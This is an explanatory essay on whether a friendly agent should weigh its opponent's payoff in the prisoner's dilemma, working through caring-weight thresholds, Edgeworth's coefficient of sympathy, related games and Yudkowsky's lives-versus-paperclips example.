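# Should a cooperative agent count its opponent's payoff as its own?

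## The question and the games it is asked about

An agent may cooperate with another because cooperation serves its own ends or because it wants the other to do well. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, usually assumes the first motive. The difference between the motives is hard to see when cooperation benefits both agents, but it becomes visible when one agent can help the other only by making itself worse off. The question is whether a friendly agent should accept that loss.

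The question came up on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, in Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. LessWrong's *Fairness* page dates the post to 16 September 2013. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted to know how two agents who disagree about what is fair can still reach a deal without either rewarding the other for asking too much.

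An anonymous commenter replied that this left something out. The commenter wrote that any friendly agent should "view utility for your opponent as utility for you too", or it is not really friendly. Such an agent should be willing to do poorly in the prisoner's dilemma if that lets its opponent do better, and an effective agent should also be inclined to avoid waste. The commenter thought such an agent could still understand exploitability, fairness and negotiation, and even use penalties to push other agents towards better outcomes. But the commenter conceded that these points do not directly help with truly selfish agents that cooperate, and so miss the point of the post. The comment is now marked on LessWrong as no longer endorsed by its author, with no reason given, and nobody in the thread went on to defend the view.

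### The prisoner's dilemma in numbers

The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players who each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher first studied the game at the Rand Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to inform on each other. Yudkowsky's post uses these payoffs, with the row player's number first:

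| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists label the four payoffs with letters. T, the temptation, is what a player gets by defecting against a cooperator (5). R is the reward for mutual cooperation (3), P is the punishment for mutual defection (2), and S, the sucker's payoff, is what a player gets by cooperating with a defector (0). Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma.

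If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. Row does better by defecting in both cases, so defection *strictly dominates* cooperation. The table is symmetrical, so the same holds for Column. If both follow this reasoning, they get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by both cooperating.

A *Nash equilibrium* is an outcome in which neither player can gain by changing only its own move. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player who switches alone to cooperation drops from 2 to 0, and it is the only one in this game. The *Pareto boundary* is the set of outcomes where neither player can do better unless the other does worse. Mutual defection is not on the boundary, since both players would gain if both cooperated. The other three outcomes are on it, including the two lopsided ones, because when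 Row gets 0 and Column gets 5, Row can gain only if Column loses.

This makes the commenter's remark about waste ambiguous. If "waste" means missing the Pareto boundary, which is roughly how the post talks about leaving value on the table, then the sucker outcome wastes nothing. If it means a lower total, then every defection wastes a point, because the players total 6 points when both cooperate, 5 when one defects and 4 when both defect. The commenter does not choose between these readings. The second fits the rest of the comment better, but it requires adding one player's points to the other's, which needs a defence.

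The same table can also be read as an opportunity to give. Whatever Column does, Row's cooperation lowers Row's payoff by 2 points and raises Column's by 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this structure with Bill, who has a blue cap and would like a red one, and Rose, who has a red cap and would like a blue one. Each can keep their cap or hand it over, and each does better by keeping it whatever the other does, but both prefer a swap to no swap. The encyclopedia also notes that some writers interpret the dilemma as a choice between selfishness and socially desirable altruism, because silence in the prison story helps the other player no matter what that player does. The commenter's friendly agent fits this interpretation easily, while a selfish agent needs another reason to cooperate.

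### Repeated play and bargaining

One such reason is that players who meet again can reward cooperation and punish defection. This reason fails if they know which round is the last. Defection dominates in that round, as it does in a single game, because no later round is left for reward or punishment. Both players can foresee this, so they gain nothing by cooperating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Over four rounds of the post's game, each player ends up with 8 points instead of the 12 they would get if both cooperated throughout.

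The argument starts from the last round, so it doesn't apply if the players never know which round that is. In his comments on Flood and Dresher's work, John Nash described a suitable strategy for this case, now known as GRIM, which is to cooperate until the other player defects and then always defect. Against GRIM, a player who defects on the post's numbers gains 2 points immediately (5 instead of 3) and loses 1 point in every later round (2 instead of 3). If each round has a chance *p* of leading to another, the expected number of later rounds is *p*/(1 − *p*). Even if both players care only about their own points, cooperation is at least as good as defection once that number reaches 2, which happens when *p* is 2/3.

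Yudkowsky's post instead assumes that the agents know each other's source code. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), which Yudkowsky co-authored, uses the logic of provability to build programs that read each other's code and can cooperate with each other even in a single round, without having identical code. Such a program never cooperates with an opponent that defects. This kind of program is a clear case of a *selfish cooperator*, an agent that gives no weight to its opponent's payoff and cooperates because doing so gets it 3 points instead of 2.

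Once agents can commit themselves like this, the difficulty lies in settling the terms of cooperation rather than in deciding whether to cooperate. A bargaining problem consists of a set of possible divisions and a *disagreement outcome*, which is what each side gets if they reach no deal. In the post's four-round game, the disagreement outcome is 8 points each. The even bargain, cooperation throughout, gives 12 each. But Column might agree to cooperate in only three rounds, on condition that Row cooperates in all four, which would give Row 9 and Column 14. Like the even bargain, this deal and its mirror image (14 for Row and 9 for Column) lie on the Pareto boundary and give both sides more than disagreement. If Column defected twice while Row cooperated throughout, Row would get 6, less than with no deal.

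The Pareto boundary narrows the choice but doesn't settle it. A piece in the review Inference makes the same point with a repeated division of 100 units between Alice and Bob. Alice may reasonably turn down a single unit if she expects to play again, because Bob learns from her refusals that he must offer more. If she will accept nothing worse than a 60–40 split in Bob's favour, and he will accept nothing below an even one, they can reach the range in between through offers and refusals. Which split they should choose within that range is a question of fairness, and sensible agents may answer it differently. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that one agent may see an outcome as fair and cooperative while another sees it as exploitation, even when everybody can see all the payoffs, since each may use a different formula for dividing the gains.

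### What the numbers stand for

None of this defines a "point", and much of the dispute depends on that definition. A *material payoff* is what a player receives in the game, such as money or years of freedom, leaving aside any concern for the other player. A *utility* is a number used to rank outcomes by everything the player cares about, which may include the other player.

Textbook presentations often move quickly from material outcomes to utilities. MacIntosh, in *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma*, starts with jail sentences, observes that both agents hate jail, and gives each a utility inversely proportional to the sentence. This step is harmless for people who care only about their own time in jail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version stipulates that both prisoners value their own freedom much more than their accomplice's welfare. Without that stipulation,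 the same jail sentences may no longer produce a dilemma, because a prisoner who would be miserable walking free while a friend served the long sentence does not rank that outcome first.

The *caring weight*, written λ (lambda), makes the difference exact. It measures how much one unit of the opponent's material payoff counts for an agent, against one unit of its own:

utility = own material payoff + λ × opponent's material payoff

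A selfish agent has λ = 0, and an agent with equal concern for both sides has λ = 1. A *friendly* agent is one whose λ is above zero for the opponent's own sake, and not as a means to some later gain. Here is how Row would rank the four outcomes of the post's table at three values of λ, if the numbers in that table are material payoffs:

| Outcome | Material payoffs (Row, Column) | λ = 0 | λ = ½ | λ = 1 |
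|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Only Row cooperates | 0, 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Only Row defects | 5, 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both defect | 2, 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

At λ = 1 cooperation dominates. Cooperating gives Row 6 rather than 5 if Column cooperates, and 5 rather than 4 if Column defects, so Row would rather cooperate alone than join in mutual defection. This is the commenter's claim in numbers. At λ = ½, Row cares about Column a good deal but still does better by defecting in both cases. If Column has the same weight, they face a prisoner's dilemma in their utilities as well as in their points.

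Philosophers have known for some time that people who care about each other can still face a prisoner's dilemma. Tilley (1999), in *Prisoners' Dilemmas and Reciprocal Altruists*, considers two players who each want only to maximise the money they collect between them. They rank every outcome identically, and a prisoner's dilemma requires players who rank the lopsided outcomes differently, so these two can never face one. But even slightly too much concern for the other can create the same dilemma as too little. Tilley shifts the weights so that each player gives .45 to his own gain and .55 to the other's satisfaction, then has them play a game in which each can keep to a split of $20 apiece or give way to the other. Giving way now dominates, so both players do it and finish with $19 apiece, which both like less than $20.

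Attaching λ to the opponent's material payoff, rather than to its *utility* as the commenter put it, also avoids a circular definition. If each of two agents counted the other's whole utility as its own, each utility would include the other. With equal weights and positive payoffs, the two equations would have no solution, because each utility would have to exceed the other. The commenter can hardly have meant that, and counting the opponent's material payoff preserves the idea.

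### Three positions

The commenter holds that a friendly agent has a caring weight above zero and should accept a worse material result, including the sucker outcome, when that helps its opponent enough.

On a rival view, a properly drawn-up payoff table already includes everything each player cares about, so an agent should maximise its own utility without adding any further concern for its opponent. A commenter in the forum discussion *Babyeater's dilemma* similarly argues that altruism is part of an agent's values, and that cooperation in the dilemma "is not about helping the other".

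The remaining position, from Yudkowsky's post, is that an agent should cooperate only on terms that give others no incentive to exploit it, and should accept less than its fair share only if the other side also gets less than its own fair share. This requires no goodwill. In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, So8res warns against assuming that agents who cooperate on such decision-theoretic grounds are therefore friendly to each other.

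These positions differ on how to weigh one agent's utility against another's. The prisoner's dilemma needs no such comparison, because each player compares only its own payoffs. If all of Column's payoffs are multiplied by ten, defection still dominates for both players. But if Row gives Column's payoffs a caring weight λ, that weight now applies to numbers ten times as large, which could reverse Row's choice. Yudkowsky concedes in his post that utilities have no natural common scale, and he assumes that somebody has supplied a fair division. An agent that values its opponent's payoff directly cannot put off choosing a common scale as easily, especially when one side counts human lives and the other counts paperclips.

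They also disagree about whether caring invites exploitation. In one lopsided deal, Row gets 9 points and Column gets 14, while each gets 8 if talks fail. Yudkowsky thinks Row should refuse, because agents who know that Row will accept such a deal will never offer a better one. A selfish Row loses 1 point by refusing. If Row counts Column's payoff fully as its own (λ = 1), the deal is worth 23 to it and failed talks are worth 16. It then loses 7 by refusing, and a Column that knows this has good reason to expect Row to give in. The commenter thought a friendly agent could understand all this and still protect itself, but did not explain how.

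## The view that a friendly agent values its opponent's payoff directly

A friend and a selfish cooperator behave alike when cooperating benefits them, so we can't tell from their behavior in those cases which one cares about its partner.

An agent that values its opponent's payoff directly can act differently from a selfish one when self-interest no longer gives it a reason to cooperate. Suppose Row and Column have cooperated for years, each ready to defect forever if the other does, and both now learn that the next round is the last. A selfish Row defects, since Column has no later round in which to punish it. Column's 3 points matter as much to Column as before, and Row can still protect them by giving up 2 of its own. The only change is that Row no longer benefits from protecting them. If Row stops cooperating for this reason, then Column's payoff was never one of its reasons for cooperating.

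The best argument for the commenter's view is that friendliness that vanishes when it stops benefiting the agent is only prudence, and a selfish agent can be as prudent as anyone. This doesn't count against prudence itself, because two selfish cooperators who get 3 points each do as well as two friends would. But a partner who is only prudent won't help someone who has nothing left to offer in return, which is when a friend is most useful.

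The economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth suggested a similar test in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881) for recognising a real utilitarian, someone who counts everybody's happiness equally, among people who often act selfishly. The test is whether the person, in a cool moment and with the alternatives clearly in view, would deliberately sacrifice his own greatest happiness to that of others. Edgeworth allowed that a utilitarian might pursue his own interests for long stretches without thinking about the matter. By this test, neither one selfish act nor years of profitable cooperation is enough to show whether an agent is friendly.

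The argument supports a weaker conclusion than the commenter claimed. An agent that gives its opponent's payoff any weight λ above zero will give up one unit whenever its opponent gains more than 1/λ units. If λ is 0.1, the opponent has to gain more than 10. Such an agent cares a little about its opponent but would still defect in the post's game. Even if a friend must be willing to lose something, that leaves open how much it must care to accept the sucker outcome.

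### Edgeworth's coefficient of effective sympathy

The formula for a friend's utility, its own payoff plus λ times the other's, goes back to a footnote on page 53 of Edgeworth's book. *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025) presents the book as part of his attempt to turn utilitarianism into an exact science, using evolutionary biology and psychophysics (the measurement of sensation). But the footnote belongs to a discussion of bargaining. Edgeworth had argued that when two parties can deal only with each other, such as a single employer and a single worker, self-interest brings them to the *contract curve*, his name for the settlements on the Pareto boundary, but doesn't determine which of these settlements they reach. He proposed choosing the settlement that gives the two parties the greatest total pleasure.

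In the footnote, Edgeworth supposes that the two bargainers, X and Y, have some sympathy with each other's interests. P stands for X's own pleasure and Π for Y's. X tries to maximise P + λΠ, where λ is "a coefficient of effective sympathy", and Y tries to maximise Π + μP. This is the formula for a friendly agent, with pleasure in place of points. Edgeworth felt free to add one person's pleasure to another's because he took it as an axiom that all pleasures are measurable and comparable. Later economists such as Lionel Robbins denied that such comparisons were scientific, as *The Inscrutability of the Mind* (Levy and Peart, 2016) recounts.

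Edgeworth added that the contract curve shrinks towards the utilitarian settlement as the coefficients of sympathy increase. For example, suppose X and Y divide 100 units of a good, and each gets pleasure equal to the square root of its own share, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. If both are selfish, each wants all 100 units and the whole range is in dispute. If both have a λ of ½, X most prefers 80 for itself and 20 for Y, while Y prefers the reverse, so they disagree only over divisions that give X between 20 and 80. If both have a λ of 1, they both want 50 each and have nothing to bargain over. This gives the commenter's view some further support, because caring can make an agent lose something in one deal and also leave it with less to fight about in general.

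Edgeworth thought people could be somewhere between selfish and utilitarian. In an appendix he describes someone for whom a neighbour's happiness "counts for a fraction", and he thought this fraction shrinks as social distance grows. Equal concern was the far end of this scale, and Edgeworth calls it "perfected utilitarian sympathy" in an earlier passage that Levy and Peart quote. He believed people already showed some sympathy at home and might one day show it in politics.

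Whether this sympathy depends on getting sympathy back matters for the commenter's view. Levy and Peart argue that Edgeworth expected it to be mutual. They rely on the words "of course" in his remark about Y, and on his term "catallactic", whose Greek root suggests reciprocity as well as exchange. The "of course" is weak evidence, because it comes from the phrase "not of course while rushing to self-gratification", which merely admits that Y isn't always in a sympathetic mood. In the algebra, neither λ nor μ depends on the other. X could have a λ of 1 while Y has a μ of zero, which fits the case the commenter had in mind, where a friendly agent faces an opponent who may not be friendly.

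### How much caring it takes to cooperate

We can work out how high λ has to be, using T, R, P and S for the temptation, reward, punishment and sucker's payoffs.

If Column cooperates, Row's cooperation gives both players R, which Row values at R + λR. If Row defects instead, it gets T and leaves Column with S, which Row values at T + λS. Cooperating is at least as good when

R + λR ≥ T + λS, or λ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

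If Column defects, Row's cooperation gives Row S and Column T, while Row's defection gives both players P. Cooperating is now at least as good when

S + λT ≥ P + λP, or λ ≥ (P − S)/(T − P).

In each fraction, the numerator is what Row gives up by cooperating, and the denominator is what Column gains from it. In the post's game these are always 2 and 3 points, so both thresholds are 2/3. This is why Row defected at a λ of ½ and cooperated at a λ of 1.

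If Column defects, a Row with a λ of 1 still cooperates, accepting 0 points so that Column gets 5 instead of 2. Some people in experiments also cooperate with a partner they know has defected. A Row that does this gives a selfish Column no reason to stop defecting, but with these payoffs the commenter is right about what a friend would do.

However, the result depends heavily on the numbers. The next table compares the post's game with two others, both ordinary prisoner's dilemmas for selfish players.

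| | T=5, R=3, P=2, S=0 | T=3.5, R=3, P=2, S=0 | T=5, R=3, P=1, S=0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ needed to cooperate with a cooperator | 2/3 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| λ needed to cooperate with a defector | 2/3 | 4/3 | 1/4 |
| Row's λ in this example | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| Row's utility if both cooperate | 6 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Row's utility if only Row cooperates | 5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Row's utility if only Row defects | 5 | 3.5 | 5 |
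| Row's utility if both defect | 4 | 4 | 1.5 |

### A friend that defects on defectors

In the middle column, the temptation payoff is 3.5. If Column defects, Row loses 2 points by cooperating and Column gains only 1.5. A Row with equal concern for both sides values that outcome at 3.5 and mutual defection at 4, so it defects. Row is as friendly as it was in the post's game, and it defects because the payoffs have changed. To cooperate with a defector here, Row would need a λ of at least 4/3.

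If Column cooperates, Row prefers 6 to 3.5 and cooperates too. So two players with a λ of 1 have two equilibria here, one where both cooperate and one where both defect. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Heckathorn (1996), in *The Dynamics and Dilemmas of Collective Action*, calls it the assurance game, because players will cooperate once they are assured that the others will. His definition requires R > T > P > S, which holds for two players with a λ of ½, whose utilities are 4.5, 3.5, 3 and 1.75. At a λ of 1, the order differs because defecting alone is worth less than mutual defection, but each player still wants to do whatever the other does, so they can end up with 2 points apiece although both would rather have 3. A brief conversation beforehand should fix this, since neither has anything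 to gain by misleading the other.

This case also shows why the commenter needs a rule against waste. If the commenter's remark about accepting a poor result is taken literally, Row should cooperate with the defector, because Column would get 3.5 points instead of 2. But if avoiding waste means keeping the total high, Row should defect, because the players get 4 points in total when both defect and only 3.5 when Row cooperates alone. The rule wouldn't exclude cooperating if waste meant missing the Pareto boundary, because the lopsided outcome is on the boundary here too.

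An agent with a λ of 1 will always follow the rule about totals, because it maximises the total. So the two parts of the comment are consistent if we read the part about sacrifice as saying that a friend should accept a loss only when its opponent gains more than the friend loses. This principle is sensible but weaker than what the commenter wrote, and it doesn't require a friend to accept the sucker outcome in every prisoner's dilemma.

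### A half-friend that gives in to defectors

In the right-hand column, mutual defection is worse than before, at 1 point each. Row now has a λ of ½, which lies between the two thresholds. If Column defects, Row cooperates, because giving up 1 point raises Column's payoff from 1 to 5. If Column cooperates, Row defects, because it would have to give up 2 points to raise Column's payoff from 0 to 3.

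Such an agent yields to opponents who defect and takes advantage of opponents who cooperate, which is odd behavior for a friend. Two such agents are playing *Chicken*, the game named after drivers who head straight for each other, each hoping the other will swerve. In the equilibria where both players choose without randomizing, one gets 5 points and the other gets nothing. Mutual cooperation isn't stable, because each player values defecting on a cooperator at 5 and cooperating with one at only 4.5.

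This result follows from the formula, which includes how much the other player receives but not how that player has behaved. A defector who stands to gain a lot therefore gets more help than a cooperator who stands to gain less. Most people's idea of friendship includes some sense of what the other person deserves. A defender of the commenter's view can either add this to the formula, in which case λ is no longer a fixed number, or say that a real friend cares enough to clear both thresholds, as a λ of 1 does in this game.

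### When friends don't know how much others care

So far Row has known what Column will do. If they choose at the same time, Row has to guess, and a sensible guess depends on how much Row thinks Column cares about Row's payoff. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, studies this problem with the same utility formula, in a game where each player knows its own caring weight but not the other's.

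Suppose Row thinks Column will cooperate with probability q. Cooperating then costs Row q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S) on average, and gives Column an average of q(R − S) + (1 − q)(T − P). Row should cooperate if its λ is at least the cost divided by the gain:

λ ≥ [q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S)] / [q(R − S) + (1 − q)(T − P)].

This is Hashidate's cutoff, rearranged slightly. At q = 1 and q = 0 it reduces to the two thresholds above.

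In the post's game, the cutoff is 2/3 for every value of q, so a friend doesn't need to guess what Column will do. In the game with a temptation of 3.5, a friend with a λ of 1 should cooperate if it thinks there is at least a one in six chance that Column will cooperate. In the Chicken example, by contrast, the half-friend cooperates only if it thinks that chance is at most two in three, so trusting Column more can lead it to defect.

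Hashidate sorts these cases by comparing T − R, the temptation to defect on a cooperator, with P − S, the loss a player has to fear from cooperating with a defector. If T − R is at least as large as P − S, and both players start with the same beliefs about how much people care, there is only one equilibrium in which they follow the same rule. If P − S is larger, there can be several. In the numerical example, T is 2, R is 1, P is 0 and S is −2, and players' caring weights are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. With these same payoffs and players, even the least caring player cooperates if everybody expects cooperation, but practically nobody cooperates if everybody expects defection.

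This is a useful warning that caring doesn't guarantee cooperation. However, Hashidate attributes the two possible outcomes to the players' private information about how much they care, which isn't necessary. If both players have a λ of ½ and both know this, the same payoffs still allow either mutual cooperation or mutual defection. Universal defection is also fragile in this example. If players expect even 10% of others to cooperate, about 14% of them care enough to cooperate. If they then expect 14%, 20% cooperate, and the share keeps rising towards 100%.

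Proposition 3.1 in the paper, which deals with players who know each other's caring weights, contains an error. As printed, it implies that players cooperate for certain when fear exceeds temptation and their opponents' weights are low. This includes a pair of players with weights of zero, which can't be right because defection strictly dominates cooperation for a selfish player. The proposition also ties a player's choice to its opponent's caring weight instead of its own. In the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this means a friend with a λ of 1 would defect against a selfish opponent, although this friend prefers to cooperate whatever the opponent does. The cutoff above doesn't rely on the proposition, since it follows from comparing Row's expected utilities.

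Hashidate also argues that players who don't trust their own estimate of how much others care will lean towards a pessimistic one, and may then stop cooperating. In the worked example, T is 10, R is 5, P is 1 and S is 0. A fully confident player believes that about 64% of possible opponents have a caring weight above a benchmark of 0.43, while a very doubtful player acts as if only about 1% do. The calculation uses a shortcut that Hashidate describes as an approximation, and in this example it seems to get the direction of the effect wrong. Pessimism makes cooperation easier here because the temptation to defect (T − R = 5) is larger than the fear of being exploited (P − S = 1). To cooperate, Row needs a caring weight (λ) of 1 if it is sure that Column will cooperate, but only 1/9 if it is sure that Column will defect. Hashidate's argument fits a stag hunt better, because there a friend who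 expects defection has a good reason to defect.

### Caring too much

The formula puts no upper limit on λ. The extreme case appears in another comment under *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, whose writer claims to have a utility function with just two entries, "Self: Zero value" and "You: Positive value". No finite λ describes such an agent, because its own payoff has no weight in the sum. According to the comment, nobody can harm this agent except by harming themselves, and conflict between other agents comes from a fault in their utility functions. The comment makes an exception for agents with a single purpose, such as one that only wants to make paperclips.

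An agent like this would never quarrel with a selfish one, since both want the selfish one to do well. But two agents like this can quarrel with each other. If they have 100 units to divide, each wants the other to take everything, and their wishes conflict as completely as those of two selfish agents. Agents that overvalue each other's payoffs less extremely have a smaller conflict of the same kind. In the square-root example, two people with a λ of 2 would each like to keep 20 units and give away 80, so they disagree over the same range as two people with a λ of ½. When both sides care equally, Edgeworth's contract curve narrows as sympathy increases to a λ of 1, then widens again.

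Altruists face a worse problem, which Heckathorn calls the *altruist's dilemma*. It arises when the payoffs have the order T > P > R > S, so that both players are better off if both defect than if both cooperate. Selfish players defect, which is also the best they can do as a pair. Altruists cooperate because the other player would prefer it, and both end up with less.

In one example, each of two people can give up 3 points to give the other 2. If both do, each ends up 1 point worse off than if neither had. Helping takes 1.5 points from the helper for each point the other gains, so anybody with a λ above 1.5 will help whatever the other does. Adding 3 to every payoff changes nobody's choice and gives the post's game with the rewards for mutual cooperation and mutual defection swapped, so each person gets 2 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect.

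Heckathorn's example is his extended family, whose older members decided that the adults were spending too much on presents for one another. They had every adult draw one name from a hat and buy a present only for that person. In his account, a prisoner's dilemma turns into an altruist's dilemma when the shared benefit becomes worth less than what people give up to provide it. A change in circumstances can cause this even if the people stay the same, so a habit of generosity that used to help everyone can begin to hurt them.

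Altruists in this position would also do badly by their own standards. Suppose both have a λ of 2. If Column pays, Row's utility is −3 if it pays too and −4 if it doesn't. If Column doesn't pay, Row's utility is 1 if it pays and 0 if it doesn't. So Row pays either way, as does Column, and both get a utility of −3 when they could have had 0. They are again in a prisoner's dilemma, with paying in place of defecting. Tilley found the same problem for players who care slightly too much about each other.

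This is a serious objection to the agent that gives itself zero value, because that agent would accept any loss to give somebody else any benefit. It doesn't apply to the anonymous commenter's friend, as long as counting the opponent's utility "as utility for you too" means giving it a weight of 1. That friend never gives up 3 points so that someone else gains 2, because the loss is larger than the gain. It defects for the same reason when helping a defector would lose it 2 points and gain the defector 1.5.

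## The view that a payoff table already contains whatever the player cares about

On the rival view, a payoff table already includes everything a player cares about, so friendliness can only change the numbers in the table. If those numbers still form a prisoner's dilemma, Row can't use its concern for Column as a further reason to cooperate, because the numbers already include it.

### Lives against paperclips

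In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, Yudkowsky (2008) complained that the usual prison story illustrates the game badly because the people who hear it aren't selfish. In his version, each prisoner faces one year in jail, and testifying takes a year off her own sentence but adds two years to the other's. A prisoner who gives the other's years more than half the weight of her own will stay silent whatever the other does, so she faces no dilemma. Teachers therefore ask students to pretend they don't care about the other prisoner. Yudkowsky thought this about as effective as asking a jury to pretend not to know how events turned out.

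He wanted an example in which people would really prefer to defect. In it, four billion people have a fatal disease that only a substance called S can cure. Humanity can produce S only by working with a paperclip maximizer from another dimension. This agent wants only more paperclips in its own universe, and it can make them out of S. Each side gets one chance to seize extra S for itself, but doing so destroys some of it. The two sides have never dealt with each other before and never will again.

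| | Maximizer cooperates | Maximizer defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Humanity cooperates** | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | 0 lives, 3 paperclips |
| **Humanity defects** | 3 billion lives, 0 paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

Whatever the maximizer does, humanity saves another billion people by defecting, and the maximizer ends up with two fewer paperclips. Concern for the maximizer's goal could justify cooperating only if one paperclip were worth at least half a billion lives. Yudkowsky also stipulates that the maximizer feels no pleasure, pain or sense of betrayal, so it has no feelings to sympathize with. But both sides still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, as in any prisoner's dilemma.

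The economist Robin Hanson commented that the entries in a payoff table should "sum up everything you care about", including the other player's result if you care about it. He added that nearly every textbook gets this right but students mostly mishear it. Yudkowsky agreed about what the numbers mean and replied that this confusion was his complaint. Teachers tell students that the numbers are utilities, then illustrate them with money or jail terms, which students naturally take to be the payoffs. Hanson agreed that the new example made the point clearer, though he would still begin an introductory course with the prisoners.

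If the payoff table already contains everything humanity cares about, somebody who tells humanity to cooperate out of friendliness is either mistaken about what it wants or asking it to want something else. Humanity might care about paperclips a little, but even if it valued each one as much as a thousand lives, cooperating would give up a billion lives for two paperclips, the equivalent of two thousand lives.

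It doesn't follow that humanity should defect. When a reader of *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* agreed with what seemed to be its conclusion ("Defect!"), Yudkowsky answered that he hadn't said he would defect. Another reader explained that the answer depends on how the two sides' decisions are related. If both sides reason so similarly that they are bound to make the same decision, humanity saves two billion people by cooperating or one billion by defecting, so it should cooperate. If the decisions are unconnected, defecting saves an extra billion. A player can take either side of this disagreement without caring about paperclips at all.

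### When friends can face a true dilemma

One reader worked backwards from the standard utilities (5, 3, 2 and 0) to the material payoffs that would produce them if both players cared about each other. The calculation treats each player's utility as a weighted average of the two payoffs. A player who weights her own payoff twice as heavily as the other's has a λ of ½, and one who weights it three times as heavily has a λ of 1/3. Averaging divides every utility by 1 + λ, which doesn't change how the player ranks the outcomes.

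| λ of both players | Both cooperate | Only Row defects (Row, Column) | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |
| 1/3 | 3, 3 | 7.5, −2.5 | 2, 2 |
| ½ | 3, 3 | 10, −5 | 2, 2 |
| 0.9 | 3, 3 | 50, −45 | 2, 2 |
| 1 | 3, 3 | impossible | 2, 2 |

The reader's figures stop at ½ and wrongly give each player 1 for mutual defection. The average of two equal payoffs is that payoff, so the entry must be 2. In general, a player who defects alone must receive 5/(1 − λ), and the cooperator must receive −5λ/(1 − λ).

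As λ rises, the game remains a true prisoner's dilemma only if the betrayer gains almost as much as the victim loses. When λ is zero, Row gains 2 points by defecting on a cooperator and Column loses 3. When λ is 0.9, Row gains 47 and Column loses 48. Close friends can therefore still face a true prisoner's dilemma, but only when one can take a great deal from the other and keep nearly all of it.

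When λ is 1, no material payoffs can produce an outcome worth 5 to one player and 0 to the other, because both players have the same utility, like Tilley's pair who want only to maximise their joint takings.

This looks like good news for the anonymous commenter, whose friend has a λ of 1. However, the result requires *both* players to have equal concern, and the commenter's friend may be facing a selfish opponent. Suppose Row has a λ of 1, Column has a λ of zero, and these are the material payoffs:

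| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 0, 3 | −5, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 0, 2 |

Column cares only about its own number in each pair, and Row cares about the sum of the two, so Row's utilities are 3 if both cooperate, 0 if only Row does, 5 if only Column does and 2 if neither does. Both players' utilities are the standard ones. Whatever Column does, Row gains 5 points by defecting and Column loses 3, so Row, as an impartial friend, wants to defect.

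Row and Column would still both be better off, by their own standards, if both cooperated. More concern for Column won't lead them to cooperate, because Row already cares as much as the commenter asked. A friend in this position needs another way to reach an agreement with a selfish opponent, which is the best evidence that the payoff-table view is right about a real gap in the commenter's view.

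If Row's weight is λ and Column's is μ, any table of utilities can arise from some set of material payoffs, unless λ × μ equals 1. When the product is 1 and both weights are positive, the two players rank the outcomes in the same order. For example, the weights could be 1 and 1, or 2 and ½.

### Unselfish agents who care about different people

Two agents can also face the dilemma when neither wants anything for itself. The paperclip maximizer has no welfare to protect, and a person negotiating with it might be acting only to help strangers.

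In a more ordinary case, two doctors on different islands each have a batch of medicine that would cure two of their own patients or three of the other doctor's. If both keep their medicine, each island has two cures. If both send it, each has three. If only one sends it, her island has none and the other has five. The post's game uses the same numbers, with points instead of patients. A doctor who cares only about her own patients will keep the medicine whatever the other does, even if she would give up her house and savings for them.

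She would need to care about patients on the other island, since becoming still more devoted to her own wouldn't help. Counting each patient there as two-thirds of one of her own would be just enough. So agents are protected from the dilemma if both are impartial between everyone affected, but being unselfish isn't enough.

To follow the commenter's advice, a doctor would have to care about what the other doctor is trying to achieve. Being very fond of the other doctor would not be enough, because she might wish her colleague a long and happy life yet give no weight to the number of people cured on her colleague's island.

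### Counting the same concern twice

If Column's utility already includes some concern for Row, Row counts its own payoff again when it counts Column's utility. Whether this matters depends on how Row combines the two utilities.

Let x₁ and x₂ be the material payoffs of Row and Column. Suppose Row gives Column's whole utility a weight of a, and Column gives Row's a weight of b:

U₁ = x₁ + aU₂

U₂ = x₂ + bU₁

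Putting the second equation into the first gives U₁ = x₁ + ax₂ + abU₁. Collecting the terms in U₁ gives

U₁ = (x₁ + ax₂)/(1 − ab).

The numerator is the usual formula for a friend, with a as the caring weight. The denominator is there because Row is pleased by its own payoff, Column is pleased that Row is pleased, and Row is pleased by that in turn, with each round adding less than the one before. If a and b are both ½, the rounds add up to 1 + ¼ + 1/16 and so on, or 4/3. Mutual cooperation in the post's game gives each player 3 points, so Row's utility is (3 + 1.5)/0.75 = 6, where the usual formula gives 4.5.

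Row's utility from every other outcome also grows by a third, to 3⅓ if it cooperates alone, 6⅔ if it defects alone and 4 if both defect. Its ranking of the outcomes doesn't change, so it still defects. If ab is less than 1, an agent that counts its opponent's whole utility therefore makes the same choices as one that gives the same weight to the opponent's material payoff.

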